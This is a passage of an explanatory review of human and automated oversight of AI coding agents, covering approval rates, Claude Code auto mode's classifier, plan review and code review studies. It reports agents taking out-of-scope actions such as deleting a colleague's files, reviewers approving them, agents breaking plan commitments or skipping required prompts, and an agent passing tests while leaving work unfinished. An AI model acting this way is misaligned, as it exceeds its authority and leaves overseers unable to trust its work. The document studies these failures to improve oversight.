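Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and Anthropic suggests that many of them are clicking reflexively. That may be true, but the approval rate can't establish it, because most of what an agent proposes is harmless. If b is the share of proposed actions that are dangerous, H the catch rate and F the false-alarm rate, then

approval rate = 1 − [bH + (1 − b)F]

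The approval rate alone does not show whether users catch dangerous commands. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 approval prompts, 10 are for dangerous commands. An attentive user refuses all 10, plus 20 harmless commands that she considers unnecessary. An inattentive user refuses one dangerous command and 29 harmless ones, more or less at random. Both approve 97%. A reviewer who refused only the dangerous commands would approve 99%, so a higher approval rate might even be a good sign.

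The approval rate has also risen, from 93% in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026. People may have become less careful since then, or the agents may have started proposing better actions. Users reject 39% of plans, so they don't approve everything, but plans may also give them more to object to. To find out whether people are careless, researchers have to plant a bad action, as in the swapped-prompt experiment, or ask them.

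### Developers who read the code but not the command

Software practitioners give mixed accounts of how carefully they read approval requests. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default (some chose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something" and said this defeated the purpose of working faster.

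Of the respondents, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. This is a sensible way to ration attention, provided that the danger is visible in the approval prompt.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 to test whether people who review an agent's code carefully are also careful about its actions. They asked how often respondents approved seven types of action without close review. The share answering "often" or "very often" ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services.

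Of the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 64 (61%) often approved at least one type of action without close review. Of the other 97 developers, 65 (67%) did. The difference could be due to chance, although a sample of this size could also miss a modest real one. How carefully a developer reviews code is therefore a poor guide to how carefully she reviews commands. Code changes stay on the screen in a list she can return to, but to judge a command she has to predict an effect that may never appear in the code.

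In Wu and colleagues' survey, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Hearing about incidents is unlikely to make people careless, so the two groups probably differ in some way the survey didn't capture. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to look less closely when the agents did ask for approval.

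These are self-reported habits from volunteers recruited mainly through social media, referrals and a paid survey platform. Wu and colleagues discarded about two-thirds of the 583 submissions, mostly because respondents had finished implausibly fast. They also note that approving a familiar, low-risk action without studying it can be reasonable. The 61% therefore measures how common the habit is and can't be used to estimate how many bad actions people approve.

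### How the automated reviewer decides

In auto mode, Claude Code first applies the user's rules, except for allow rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code. It then lets through read-only actions and most edits to files in the working folder. The classifier, the model that acts as automated reviewer, checks the remaining actions, mainly shell commands and network requests. In the invoicing job, it would probably check only the migration, because the refund function, its tests and the rewritten policy are ordinary edits in the working folder.

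The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's standing instructions. It doesn't receive the results that tools return. It also doesn't receive the agent's explanations, because they might persuade it to make a bad decision. Anthropic found that including both made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. But without them, if a user asks the agent to cancel "my job" and the agent names a particular job, the classifier can't check whether the agent looked the name up or invented it.

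Review happens in two stages. A fast stage answers only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the model considers the same evidence again and reasons through it before deciding. Anthropic measured both stages in March 2026, using 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and 52 real "overeager" actions, in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
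|---|---|---|
| Fast stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The slower stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more bad actions through. The 17% is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic has since moved the classifier to a newer model, so the current rates may differ.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes) doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic concedes that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action.

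Checking whether the user consents to an action also misses some mistakes. The classifier blocks migrations of production databases by default, so it might well stop the one in the invoicing job. But the owner wants the agent to run that migration on the live database, so she could confirm this and clear the block. The agent would then write the wrong deadline into every record.

### When the request leaves out the limits

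An independent test gave much worse results than Anthropic's. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran three coding agents with automated reviewers on 128 operations tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. Many of the requests were loosely worded. In one, the user asked the agent to delete outdated files from a range of experiments without saying whose. According to the benchmark, the agent was allowed to delete only the user's own files, but it proposed deleting a colleague's, and the reviewer approved.

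The researchers then added one sentence to each request stating its limits, and had the reviewers judge the same actions again:

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorised actions blocked | Out-of-scope approved, limits stated | Authorised blocked, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 54% (13 of 24) | 37% | 8% | 2% |
| Codex | 93% (78 of 84) | 10% | 20–26% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% (28 of 35) | 31% | 20% | 2% |

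With the original requests, none of the reviewers blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than authorised ones. They were also inconsistent. When Yang and colleagues gave Claude Code's reviewer the same 24 actions three times with those requests, it missed 13, then 10, then 16.

This result is consistent with the 89% from the swapped-prompt experiment, where the commands were obviously dangerous. Here, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read, so a reviewer could only have guessed it. The user might have known the rule, which is the best argument for asking her, as long as the prompt shows whose files the agent is about to delete.

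Stating the limits also changed what the agents did. In 384 complete reruns with the extra sentence, none of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action, so the reviewers had nothing to catch. But the extra sentences came from the benchmark's own answers, and a real user has to think of the right limit herself. The owner of the invoicing program, for example, would have had to write "30 days from payment" from the start.

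### When the decision returns to a person

Auto mode still asks the user to approve some actions. When the classifier blocks an action, it returns a reason to the agent, which usually tries another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Anthropic's software pauses auto mode and goes back to permission prompts. Automated review resumes once the user approves the prompted action. Ask rules always bring up a prompt. A user can also state a limit in conversation, such as "don't push", and the classifier will enforce it. But that limit can be lost when the software summarises a long conversation, so a deny rule is safer for anything important.

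With this arrangement, users see far fewer prompts, and those they see are more likely to matter. Yan's experiment gives some reason to doubt that users will judge these prompts better. In another version of the simulated day, a model allowed eight of the 18 actions and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the task. The 44 people in this group approved 46% of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 40% among those who had to approve everything. The prompts in both versions used the same neutral descriptions, without explaining what might be wrong with an action.

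## When should an agent stop and ask?

The timing of an agent's questions matters as well as their number. An agent that asks after every step takes up the user's time and attention, while one that asks only at the end may build most of its work on an early mistake. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, looked for the schedule between these extremes that takes the least of the user's time.

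### Confirm, diagnose, correct, redo

The researchers first watched eight people use existing agents for five tasks, such as booking a trip or copying invoices into a spreadsheet. Most of them handled mistakes the same way. They looked at the result to *confirm* that it was what they wanted. If it wasn't, they read the record from the beginning to *diagnose* which step had gone wrong first. They then told the agent how to *correct* that step and waited while it *redid* everything from there on. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end, but one said of checking every step, "I'd rather do it myself".

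The model adds up the time all this takes. Suppose the user has verified the work up to step i and will next check it after step j. With constant costs, the expected time to reach a correct finish is

T(i, j) = C + P(i, j) · V(j) + Σ q(m) · [(m − i)D + F + (j − m + 1)R + V(m − 1)]

C is the time to confirm a result, D the time to inspect one step during diagnosis, F the time to explain the correction, and R the time for the agent to redo one step. P(i, j) is the probability that every step from i + 1 to j is right. The sum runs over those same steps, and q(m) is the probability that step m is the first wrong one. V(i), the expected time from step i if the user picks the best next check, is the smallest T(i, j) over all j.

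The user always spends C on the check. If the work is right, she continues from step j. If the first mistake was at step m, she inspects the steps up to it, explains the correction and waits for the agent to redo steps m to j. Only the steps before m then count as verified, because the redone ones can fail again.

A dynamic program finds the best schedule by building up from smaller versions of the problem. It starts at the last step, where there is always a check, and works backwards, reusing the values of V already found. Zhou and colleagues leave out F at this stage. The user has to explain every correction eventually, so F doesn't affect where the checks should go.

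### A worked example with five steps

In the paper's example, an agent has a five-step job and gets the steps right with probability 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Its chance of finishing without an error is the product of these, about 32%. Confirming, inspecting a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time.

If the user has already verified four steps, the only possible check is after step 5. It costs one unit. With probability 0.15 the step is wrong, in which case she spends a unit on diagnosis, the agent spends a unit redoing the step, and she is back where she started:

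V(4) = 1 + 0.15 × [1 + 1 + V(4)]

This gives V(4) ≈ 1.53. With three steps verified, the expected total is 3.06 units if she checks after step 4 and 2.39 if she waits until after step 5, so she should wait.

Working back to the start gives an expected total of 7.8 units if the first check comes after step 1, 7.5 if it comes after step 2, and 8.0 if it comes after step 3. Later first checks are worse. The best schedule is to check after step 2 and again at the end, which makes sense because the first two steps are the least reliable. If step 2 turns out to be wrong, the agent redoes it and the next check moves to just after step 3.

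Checking after every step would take about 9.0 units, and checking only at the end would take about 9.7. Having an early check matters more than exactly where it is placed.

The best number of checks depends heavily on the agent's accuracy. In a simulated 16-step image-editing job, the best schedule had a check after nearly every step when the agent's accuracy per step was 70% or lower, and a single check at the end when it was 99%. Checks should be further apart when confirming takes longer, and closer together when diagnosing errors or redoing work takes longer. More of them should fall around steps where the agent is unreliable.

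### The experiment with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule on 48 people from a university community. A simulated agent filled a shopping cart, edited an image and played the cooking game Overcooked, making mistakes that the researchers had seen real agents make. Participants supervised each type of task twice, once with the model's schedule and once with a single check at the end. Each participant also did one trial in which the agent made no mistake.

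With the intermediate checks, the average time per task fell from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%, and 39 of the 48 participants (81%) preferred them. The checks reduced the time by about 29% when the mistake came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but tasks with late mistakes took 4.5% longer. This is fairly encouraging for real agents, since Zhao and colleagues found that the decisive error in failed coding runs came at a median of step 7 out of 27.

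The benefit may still be smaller than 13.5% in everyday use. Six of every seven trials contained a mistake, but at the accuracy assumed in the model for these tasks, only about two-thirds of runs would. In a run without mistakes, the extra checks only add time. The experiment also didn't compare the calculated schedule with a simple rule such as checking once halfway through, so most of the benefit might come from having any early check.

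### If the user doesn't recognise the mistake

The model assumes that a result is clearly right or wrong, that mistakes carry forward, and that the user reviews the steps in order. Once she confirms a step, the model treats all earlier steps as correct. Above all, it assumes that she recognises an error when she sees one. This was probably easy in the experiment, where participants knew what the finished cart or image should look like. But in the earlier observation study, people failed to identify an error in five of the 40 tasks. In two of these, the agent had booked a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport links, and it wasn't obvious whether that was a mistake.

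Suppose the user in the five-step example recognises a faulty result only half the time and never returns to work she has confirmed. The same calculation now favours a single check at the end, and the expected time falls from 7.5 units to about 4.1. The job is faster because she repairs fewer mistakes, so by this measure a user who approves everything is the most efficient. But about 46% of her finished jobs are wrong. Moving the checks doesn't change that percentage, because each mistake still has only one chance of being caught.

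So minimising time is a sensible goal only when the catch rate is high. More frequent checks could still help a user who misses more mistakes, if each check gave her a new chance to notice old ones or if she judged short stretches of work more accurately than long ones. In the experiment, each confirmation took 38% less time with intermediate checks because there was less to review. But people tire of being asked, and Anthropic's testers caught even fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts than at the start.

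### Why users reject more plans than actions

Plan approval puts a check before the first edit. The user can approve the agent's draft, reject it or ask for revisions.

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts, and suggests that they examine plans more closely. They may well do so, but the same figures could arise if users examined both equally closely, because a plan contains many decisions and disagreeing with one is enough reason to reject it. If a user objects to 3% of individual decisions, and each plan contains 16 unrelated ones, she will object to at least one decision in 39% of plans.

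Plans may also need more changes. An agent drafts its plan from only the user's request, which is often vague, while many of its later commands follow from what the user has already agreed to. Rejecting a plan is also a normal way to ask for a better one, and no work is lost. To separate the effect of attention from these other explanations, researchers would have to plant the same fault in plans and in permission prompts and compare how often users catch it.

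Not all users are this critical. The software company Atlassian built an agent called HULA, which had to get an engineer's approval for its plan before writing code. *Human-In-the-Loop Software Development Agents* (2024) and Atlassian's *Introducing HULA* report what happened to 663 work items over two months:

| Stage reached | Work items | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer gave the item to HULA | 663 | |
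| HULA produced a plan | 527 | 79% |
| Engineer approved the plan | 433 | 82% |
| HULA produced code | 376 | 87% |
| Code became a pull request | 95 | 25% |
| Pull request was merged | 56 | 59% |

Only 13% of the plans that engineers approved led to merged code. Some of the other plans may still have been good, since HULA may have carried them out badly, and some engineers may have been trying out the tool or may have copied parts of its code by hand. HULA also used 2024 models, which were much weaker than today's. But an engineer's approval of a plan was a poor guide to whether usable code would follow.

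### How closely people read plans

In *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026), ten software practitioners described how they review plans. Six said they skimmed them, limited the time they spent or just let them through. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they expected to inspect the code later or could undo it. One of them read at most a page before accepting, and estimated that reading a skipped section would have saved 30 minutes during deployment.

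Careful reading also has limits, because a plan can depend on facts it doesn't mention. One practitioner described a plan that was impossible because of a network restriction recorded deep in another team's wiki. Another said that some constraints existed only "in someone's head". The refund deadline is this kind of constraint, and a vague plan would leave out the agent's assumption about it.

Felder and colleagues built Waypoint, an extension for the VS Code editor, to make such assumptions visible. It requires the agent to list its assumptions and state whether it found evidence for them in the code. The agent's plan must also show which sources it couldn't reach, which alternatives it rejected, and how to test each part of the result. Developers can comment on particular passages, edit the plan or reject an assumption before letting the agent start.

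Sixteen developers then planned two new features for an unfamiliar bookmark manager, one with Waypoint and the other with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex. With Waypoint, the review and revision stage took an average of 18.0 minutes instead of 8.2. The developers also made more requests, and more of these concerned substance:

| What the developers' requests concerned | Waypoint | Ordinary plan mode |
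|---|---|---|
| Tests or other evidence | 20 | 6 |
| Required behaviour of the software | 15 | 7 |
| Presentation of the plan | 7 | 12 |
| All requests, questions and comments | 83 | 54 |

This is a real improvement in what people talked about, but Felder and colleagues didn't plant faults in the plans, so nobody knows how many the developers missed. In seven of the 32 sessions, the developer raised nothing. The developers were more willing to let the agent carry out a Waypoint plan without further changes (3.9 against 3.4 on a five-point scale), yet they did no better on a short quiz about the code and the plan. Some of their extra confidence may therefore have come from the format.

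### Agents don't always follow the plan

The researchers then had agents carry out all 32 accepted plans without human involvement and traced 51 commitments that developers had added during review, such as a particular test or a rule about how deletion should work. Agents kept 31 of the 33 commitments in the Waypoint plans and 11 of the 18 in the ordinary ones.

One ordinary plan committed the agent to comparing the finished work with every requirement, but the agent never did. Another committed it to routing database access through a single new module, to avoid changing 83 places in the code separately. The agent created the module but connected only one place to it and edited many of the others individually.

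Waypoint's better record can't be credited to plan review alone. Its plans contained a different mix of commitments, and Waypoint also instructed the agent to run the agreed checks and record the evidence while it worked. Its implementations also cost more and took longer, averaging $4.15 and 21.7 minutes, compared with $3.29 and 15.0 minutes.

All 32 implementations passed every test of the features' required behaviour, as did 16 others that agents produced without a plan. But the tests covered only part of the work, and one implementation from an ordinary plan passed them even though the agent had stopped after the server code and left out the web and mobile changes. Reviewing the plan for a clearly specified feature may therefore do little to improve its main behaviour and more to improve the details that only the developer cares about.

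### Seventeen developers and their shortcuts

Some developers nevertheless treat the plan as a reliable account of what the agent will do. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents in July and August 2025. Five of them checked the plan, which is short, and spent less effort on the code. One said they look only at the plan and the end result, and don't care "what it does in between".

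The interviews show why people want a shortcut. The developers did some of all four kinds of oversight, but not in equal amounts:

- **Control in advance:** Some spent a lot of time on this, while others kept the default settings.
- **Planning together:** They put a lot of effort into this, but found it hard to know how much detail the agent needed.
- **Monitoring:** They rarely watched the agent work, and when they did, they mostly glanced at its log. One reason may be that they gave it small tasks that finished quickly.
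- **Review afterwards:** They talked about this the most. Reading code they hadn't written was slow, and each time the agent fixed something they felt they had to review everything again.

They used three other shortcuts at this last stage. They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed the agent's output and explanations for anything odd, and trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject themselves. One had known the programming language Go for about a month when they released a feature written in it, after reading every line and deciding that the lines "looked legit". Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt safer when they agreed, although two agents can easily make the same wrong guess from the same vague request.

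Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked at the same large technology company as the researchers, and most of the sample had generous access to tools. Interviews like these can identify habits, but they can't establish how common those habits are or how many errors each shortcut lets through. Still, trusting the plan looks risky because agents broke seven of the 18 commitments in Waypoint's comparison group.

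### Does it help to follow the agent's record?

Someone who doesn't want to rely on the plan can read the record of what the agent did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works in three studies of 12 people each. All participants worked at a large technology company and had some experience with agents. The agent, Magentic-UI, browses the web and shows its plan, each action and a series of screenshots.

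The first study used the ordinary record. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none of them got the right answer.

For the second study, the researchers prepared three kinds of summary by hand and asked people whether the agent's answer was correct. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between formats, so the ranking is only suggestive. But people who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart makes a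 sensible process easy to see and can hide a mistake inside a step.

The third study compared the ordinary display with one that combined the list of requirements and assumptions with the full record. People who found an error took 230 seconds on average with the combined display, down from 271 with the ordinary one. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, a difference too small to mean much with 12 participants. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that accuracy rose because they rejected two fewer correct answers with the combined one.

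However, the new display made them more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. They rated their confidence in these at 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 with the old display. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks beside the requirements contributed to this. The display showed a tick whenever the agent had recorded a requirement as met, even if the agent was wrong.

### Asking by risk

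Zhou and colleagues' model counts only time, so it treats a deleted database as a step to redo. They suggest that future versions should include money and harm, and should perhaps always ask before a high-stakes action. A simple way to express this is that an agent should ask when

q × h × L > c

where q is the chance that the action is wrong, h the chance that the user will catch the mistake if asked, L the loss if it goes through, and c the cost of asking. Suppose a question takes half a minute to answer, the user catches half of all mistakes, and 2% of actions are wrong. If a mistake in the refund policy takes five minutes to fix, asking saves an expected 0.05 minutes and isn't worth it. If a faulty migration takes eight hours to put right, asking saves 4.8 minutes and is clearly worthwhile.

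Under this rule, asking the user also accomplishes little if she can't tell a good migration from a bad one, because h is then close to zero. This is true however dangerous the action is. It would be better to spend the effort on making the mistake visible.

The harder problem is estimating these quantities for each action. In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and colleagues (2026) try to teach a coding agent when to ask, based on a developer's past decisions. They first surveyed 21 software engineers, of whom 11 wanted an agent to check in at key milestones and two wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened. Their agent, also called Hedwig, scores each proposed action using 13 features, including the size and type of the change, how much other code it affects, and how often the developer has refused similar actions. It carries out high-scoring actions silently, carries out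 middle-scoring ones but lists them for later inspection, and stops to ask about the lowest-scoring ones. Each approval or refusal adjusts the scoring.

The evaluation was small and involved no real users. Shukla and colleagues trained Hedwig on invented decisions by a cautious developer and a permissive one, then gave it two programming tasks with 11 file changes in total. For comparison, they gave Claude Code written instructions describing the same preferences. A separate model, Claude Opus 4.7, judged which changes each developer would have wanted to approve:

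| Invented developer | Questions the judge wanted | Questions Hedwig asked | Questions Claude Code asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 4 | 6, including all 4 | 2, both among the 4 |
| Permissive | 0 | 4 | 0 |

With the cautious developer, Claude Code made two changes without asking, although its instructions explicitly told it to ask about them. A written preference is therefore less dependable than a rule enforced by the surrounding software. Hedwig always asked when it should have, but it also asked too often, particularly with the permissive developer, partly because its designers wanted it to keep asking about certain structural changes. Each condition ran only once, so the numbers illustrate how the system behaves but don't establish which one is better.

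A deeper weakness of learning from approvals is that a careless user could train the agent to stop asking about the things she overlooks. If a tired developer approves five changes without reading them, Hedwig treats this as evidence that such changes are safe and asks about them less often. The score also depends on the model's reported confidence, and that dependence grew with training for both developers. Yet one developer Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed complained that the agent sounded very confident even when it was wrong.

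Hedwig doesn't yet take into account whether a change is reversible, which is the main difference between editing the refund policy and running the migration on live records. But it lets developers set hard limits, and the owner could use one to make the agent ask before every migration. That would give her a chance to stop the mistake, as long as the question included the words "from the invoice date".

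## Do people find the errors in finished work?

If nobody corrects the refund date in the plan, reviewing the finished changes is the owner's last chance to notice it before her customers do. Software projects have a standard way of reviewing changes, so researchers can study it in experiments and public records. In an experiment published in October 2026, programmers fixed 28 of 71 silent defects and were usually confident about the ones they missed.

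### From diff to merge

A developer or an agent makes changes in a separate copy of the project, then opens a *pull request*, a request to add them to the main copy. The reviewer reads a *diff*, which shows the lines removed and added. She can comment on particular lines, and she ends her review by approving, requesting changes, or leaving comments without a verdict. Automated tests usually run as well. Someone with permission then merges the pull request.

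A diff shows what the agent changed, but not what it should have done. In the invoicing job, the owner would see a new line that adds 30 days to the issue date. The line is tidy and runs without errors, and nothing near it mentions the payment date. To find the error, she has to compare the line with what she meant.

Many pull requests from agents get little visible scrutiny. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that projects accepted 83.8% of them, compared with 91.0% of those from people, and merged most of both kinds without revision. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites an earlier finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no recorded human review, although someone may have read them without recording it.

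Reviewers say they are stricter with agents. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, a survey of 239 practitioners by Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), 61.1% reported requiring more evidence for an AI-written pull request than for a human one. If doubts remained, 43.9% would block an AI-written pull request, compared with 19.4% for a human one. More than half (55.2%) said that reasoning through the critical cases themselves would be enough evidence to approve AI-written code, which is a good standard that people don't always meet.

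### Six short functions and a coding agent

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to produce six short Python functions with a coding agent. Most participants rated their Python skills as intermediate. They could read and edit the agent's code, run it on their own inputs, ask the agent questions and reread the requirements. The code had to pass a supplied set of checks before they could hand it in. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality.

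The tasks came in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's first version was correct in one task, contained a silent defect in another, and failed visibly in the third, with a comment explaining the failed checks. The order varied between participants.

One task was to total each member's charges at a business, subtracting refunds and leaving out cancelled charges. The silently defective version left out refunds as well, but still passed the supplied checks. A participant could expose the fault by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should total zero.

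Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with usable results (39%). The rate depended heavily on the defect. Nine of 12 people fixed the refund fault, but only one of 12 noticed that a timetable program merged two classes when one began exactly as the other ended. A different set of defects could easily have produced a much higher or lower overall rate.

Reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to whether they have missed a defect. Participants missed the defect in 43 tasks, and in 34 of these (79%) they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, average confidence was 4.12 when they missed the defect and 4.30 when they fixed it.

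### Where the checking broke down

Most participants did more than run the supplied checks. Dissanayake and colleagues used their messages, test inputs and edits to trace how far each attempt got:

| What happened in the silent-defect task | Tasks |
|---|---|
| No check beyond the supplied ones | 6 |
| Only generic checks | 23 |
| A check of a plausible but unrelated risk | 5 |
| A check that exposed the defect, but the participant misread the result | 5 |
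| The participant recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed after a relevant check | 26 |
| Fixed by another route | 2 |

Generic checks included rerunning the example from the task description, or asking the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for. In 29 of the 43 misses, participants went no further than this. When they examined a risk that came from the requirements, they fixed the defect in 26 of 40 tasks. Better programmers may have been more likely to choose such checks, so this isn't a clean measure of how much a good check helps. Still, these counts indicate that most of the difficulty was in deciding what to test.

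The owner of the invoicing program could make the same mistake. She could run the agent's refund tests, ask it to look for bugs and try a refund on an invoice paid the day it was issued, and find nothing wrong. To find the error, she would need to try a refund for a customer who paid three weeks late, and she would think of that only if she already suspected that the two dates matter. Code that passes its tests can have other problems too, and maintainers reject some patches that pass every test.

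### Time and skill

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time went on repairing the defect, so another five minutes of looking wouldn't necessarily have helped participants find the defects they missed. They also spent more of their time not typing on tasks where they found the defect (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking.

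Unlike confidence, people's ratings of their own thoroughness gave some indication of whether they had caught a defect. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated their checking an average of 0.93 points higher on a five-point scale for the one they caught. People seem to know roughly when they have checked more than usual, even if they can't tell whether they have checked enough.

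More skilled programmers also fixed a larger share of their silent defects. The six beginners fixed 17%, the 23 intermediate programmers 39% and the seven advanced ones 57%. These groups are small, but the direction is unsurprising. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so knowing how to delegate to an agent doesn't seem to substitute for knowing the programming language.

Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their first-round results. They checked beyond the supplied tests about as often as before, but chose more relevant checks and recognised more of the faults. Learning about their own misses may have helped, or they may have improved with practice. One participant also suspected "a trap" after failing a task, and such suspicion is useful in an experiment but harder to sustain at work. The experiment can't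 separate these explanations because it had no comparison group that went without the results.

### The short effect of a visible failure

A visible failure might also make people more careful. In interviews before the experiment, one AI user recalled that an invented citation had "snapped me out of it". In the experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that immediately followed a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between.

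A visible failure seems to act as a warning that wears off after a single success, though chance probably exaggerated this result. The 24 tasks came from 12 people and the 11 from six, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. Participants also fixed roughly 40% of silent defects whether the visible failure came before or after them in the round. If the warning had simply worn off, the rate should have returned to about 40% rather than fallen to 9%. The result did survive an adjustment for task difficulty.

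The experiment also differs from ordinary code review. The functions were short, the defects were planted, and one participant said the tasks "felt low stakes". A reviewer at work may know the program well and have to deal with its faults later, which should help her find errors, but she often has a much longer diff to read.

### Reviewers who see agents' work for months

Approval fatigue can set in within a single session of permission prompts. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for a slower change among people who review agents' pull requests. They used public GitHub records from about seven months in 2025, covering 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests.

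The researchers put each person's reviews in order, divided them into tenths and pooled the results:

| | Earliest tenth | Latest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the changes | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Most of the other reviews were comments without a verdict, so an approval rate of 28% doesn't mean that reviewers rejected the rest. A simpler comparison of each person's earlier and later reviews shows a smaller rise in the approval rate, from 30.1% to 36.8%. The rate rose for 52% of reviewers and fell for 28%.

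Reviewers wrote less because they left fewer comments, and the comments themselves hardly changed. In *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) analysed 10,104 comments from the same records and found that they averaged 17.6 words in the earliest tenth and 17.5 in the latest. The comments contained about as much technical detail and as many concrete suggestions as before. This makes it less convincing that reviewers simply lost interest, since inattentive reviewers might be expected to write vaguer comments too.

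### Habituation or better agents?

*Habituation* would mean that reviewers look less carefully because earlier pull requests turned out fine. Alternatively, the agents' work may have improved, so reviewers had less to object to. Developers did update the agents during 2025. Yu and colleagues favour habituation but accept that they can't rule out improvement in the agents.

Between January and June, the approval rate for agents' pull requests rose, while the rate for people's pull requests in the same projects fell from 37.8% to 29.1%. This is good evidence that reviewers didn't become more lenient in general, but better agents would produce the same pattern. The typical pull request didn't get smaller either, so by that measure reviewers weren't getting easier work.

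Their main evidence that reviewers inspected the code less closely, and had not merely learned to trust the agents, is that the reviewers whose approvals rose most also cut back most on comments. But a comment usually records something that the reviewer wants changed, so better code should attract fewer comments even from a reviewer who reads every line.

Stronger evidence is that the number of agent pull requests someone had already reviewed predicted approval better than the date did. If improvements to the agents explained the approvals, the date should have been the better predictor. However, experience and date are hard to separate, because each person's later reviews also have later dates. Experience could also improve the work itself, if reviewers learn which jobs to give an agent and how to describe them.

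The median time from opening a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but this mostly measures how long the request waited rather than how long anyone spent reading it.

An invented example shows what data could settle the matter. Suppose 20% of agents' pull requests have a serious defect, and reviewers reject half of the defective ones and 10% of the sound ones:

| | Approved | Defective, among those approved |
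|---|---|---|
| At the start | 82% | 12% |
| Agents improve, and only 10% of pull requests are defective | 86% | 6% |
| Reviewers tire, and reject only 30% of the defective ones | 86% | 16% |

The approval rate rises by the same amount whether the agents improve or the reviewers tire, but defects in merged code fall in the first case and rise in the second. Yu, Liu and Zhang therefore call defect rates after merging the cleanest test. Even these could mislead if both happened at once, because the effects might cancel out. Researchers could directly measure the share of defects reviewers catch by planting some, with the project's consent, early and late in a reviewer's experience. They could also give old and new pull requests to fresh reviewers without revealing the dates.

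Some data on merged code exist, but not in the form this test needs. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked for later pull requests that repaired a fault in an earlier one. Over the same period, 3.7% of agents' merged pull requests and 2.3% of people's received such a fix within 30 days. Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

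Results for reverts, where a project undoes a merged change altogether, are more mixed. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that, over 90 days, projects reverted pull requests from Codex about half as often as those from people, and pull requests from Devin, another coding agent, about 1.3 times as often. The other three agents' revert rates were statistically indistinguishable from people's. Yet Codex had the highest rate of follow-up fixes in the other study, so how agents compare depends a lot on the measure.

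Neither result shows whether individual reviewers let more defects through as they gained experience. Both include only faults that someone noticed in time, and a wrong refund deadline could easily go unnoticed for more than 30 days. The evidence suggests that reviewers changed their behaviour modestly. It is reasonable to suspect habituation, but the evidence does not establish it as the cause. The review records end in July 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since then.

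### Making the reviewer decide first

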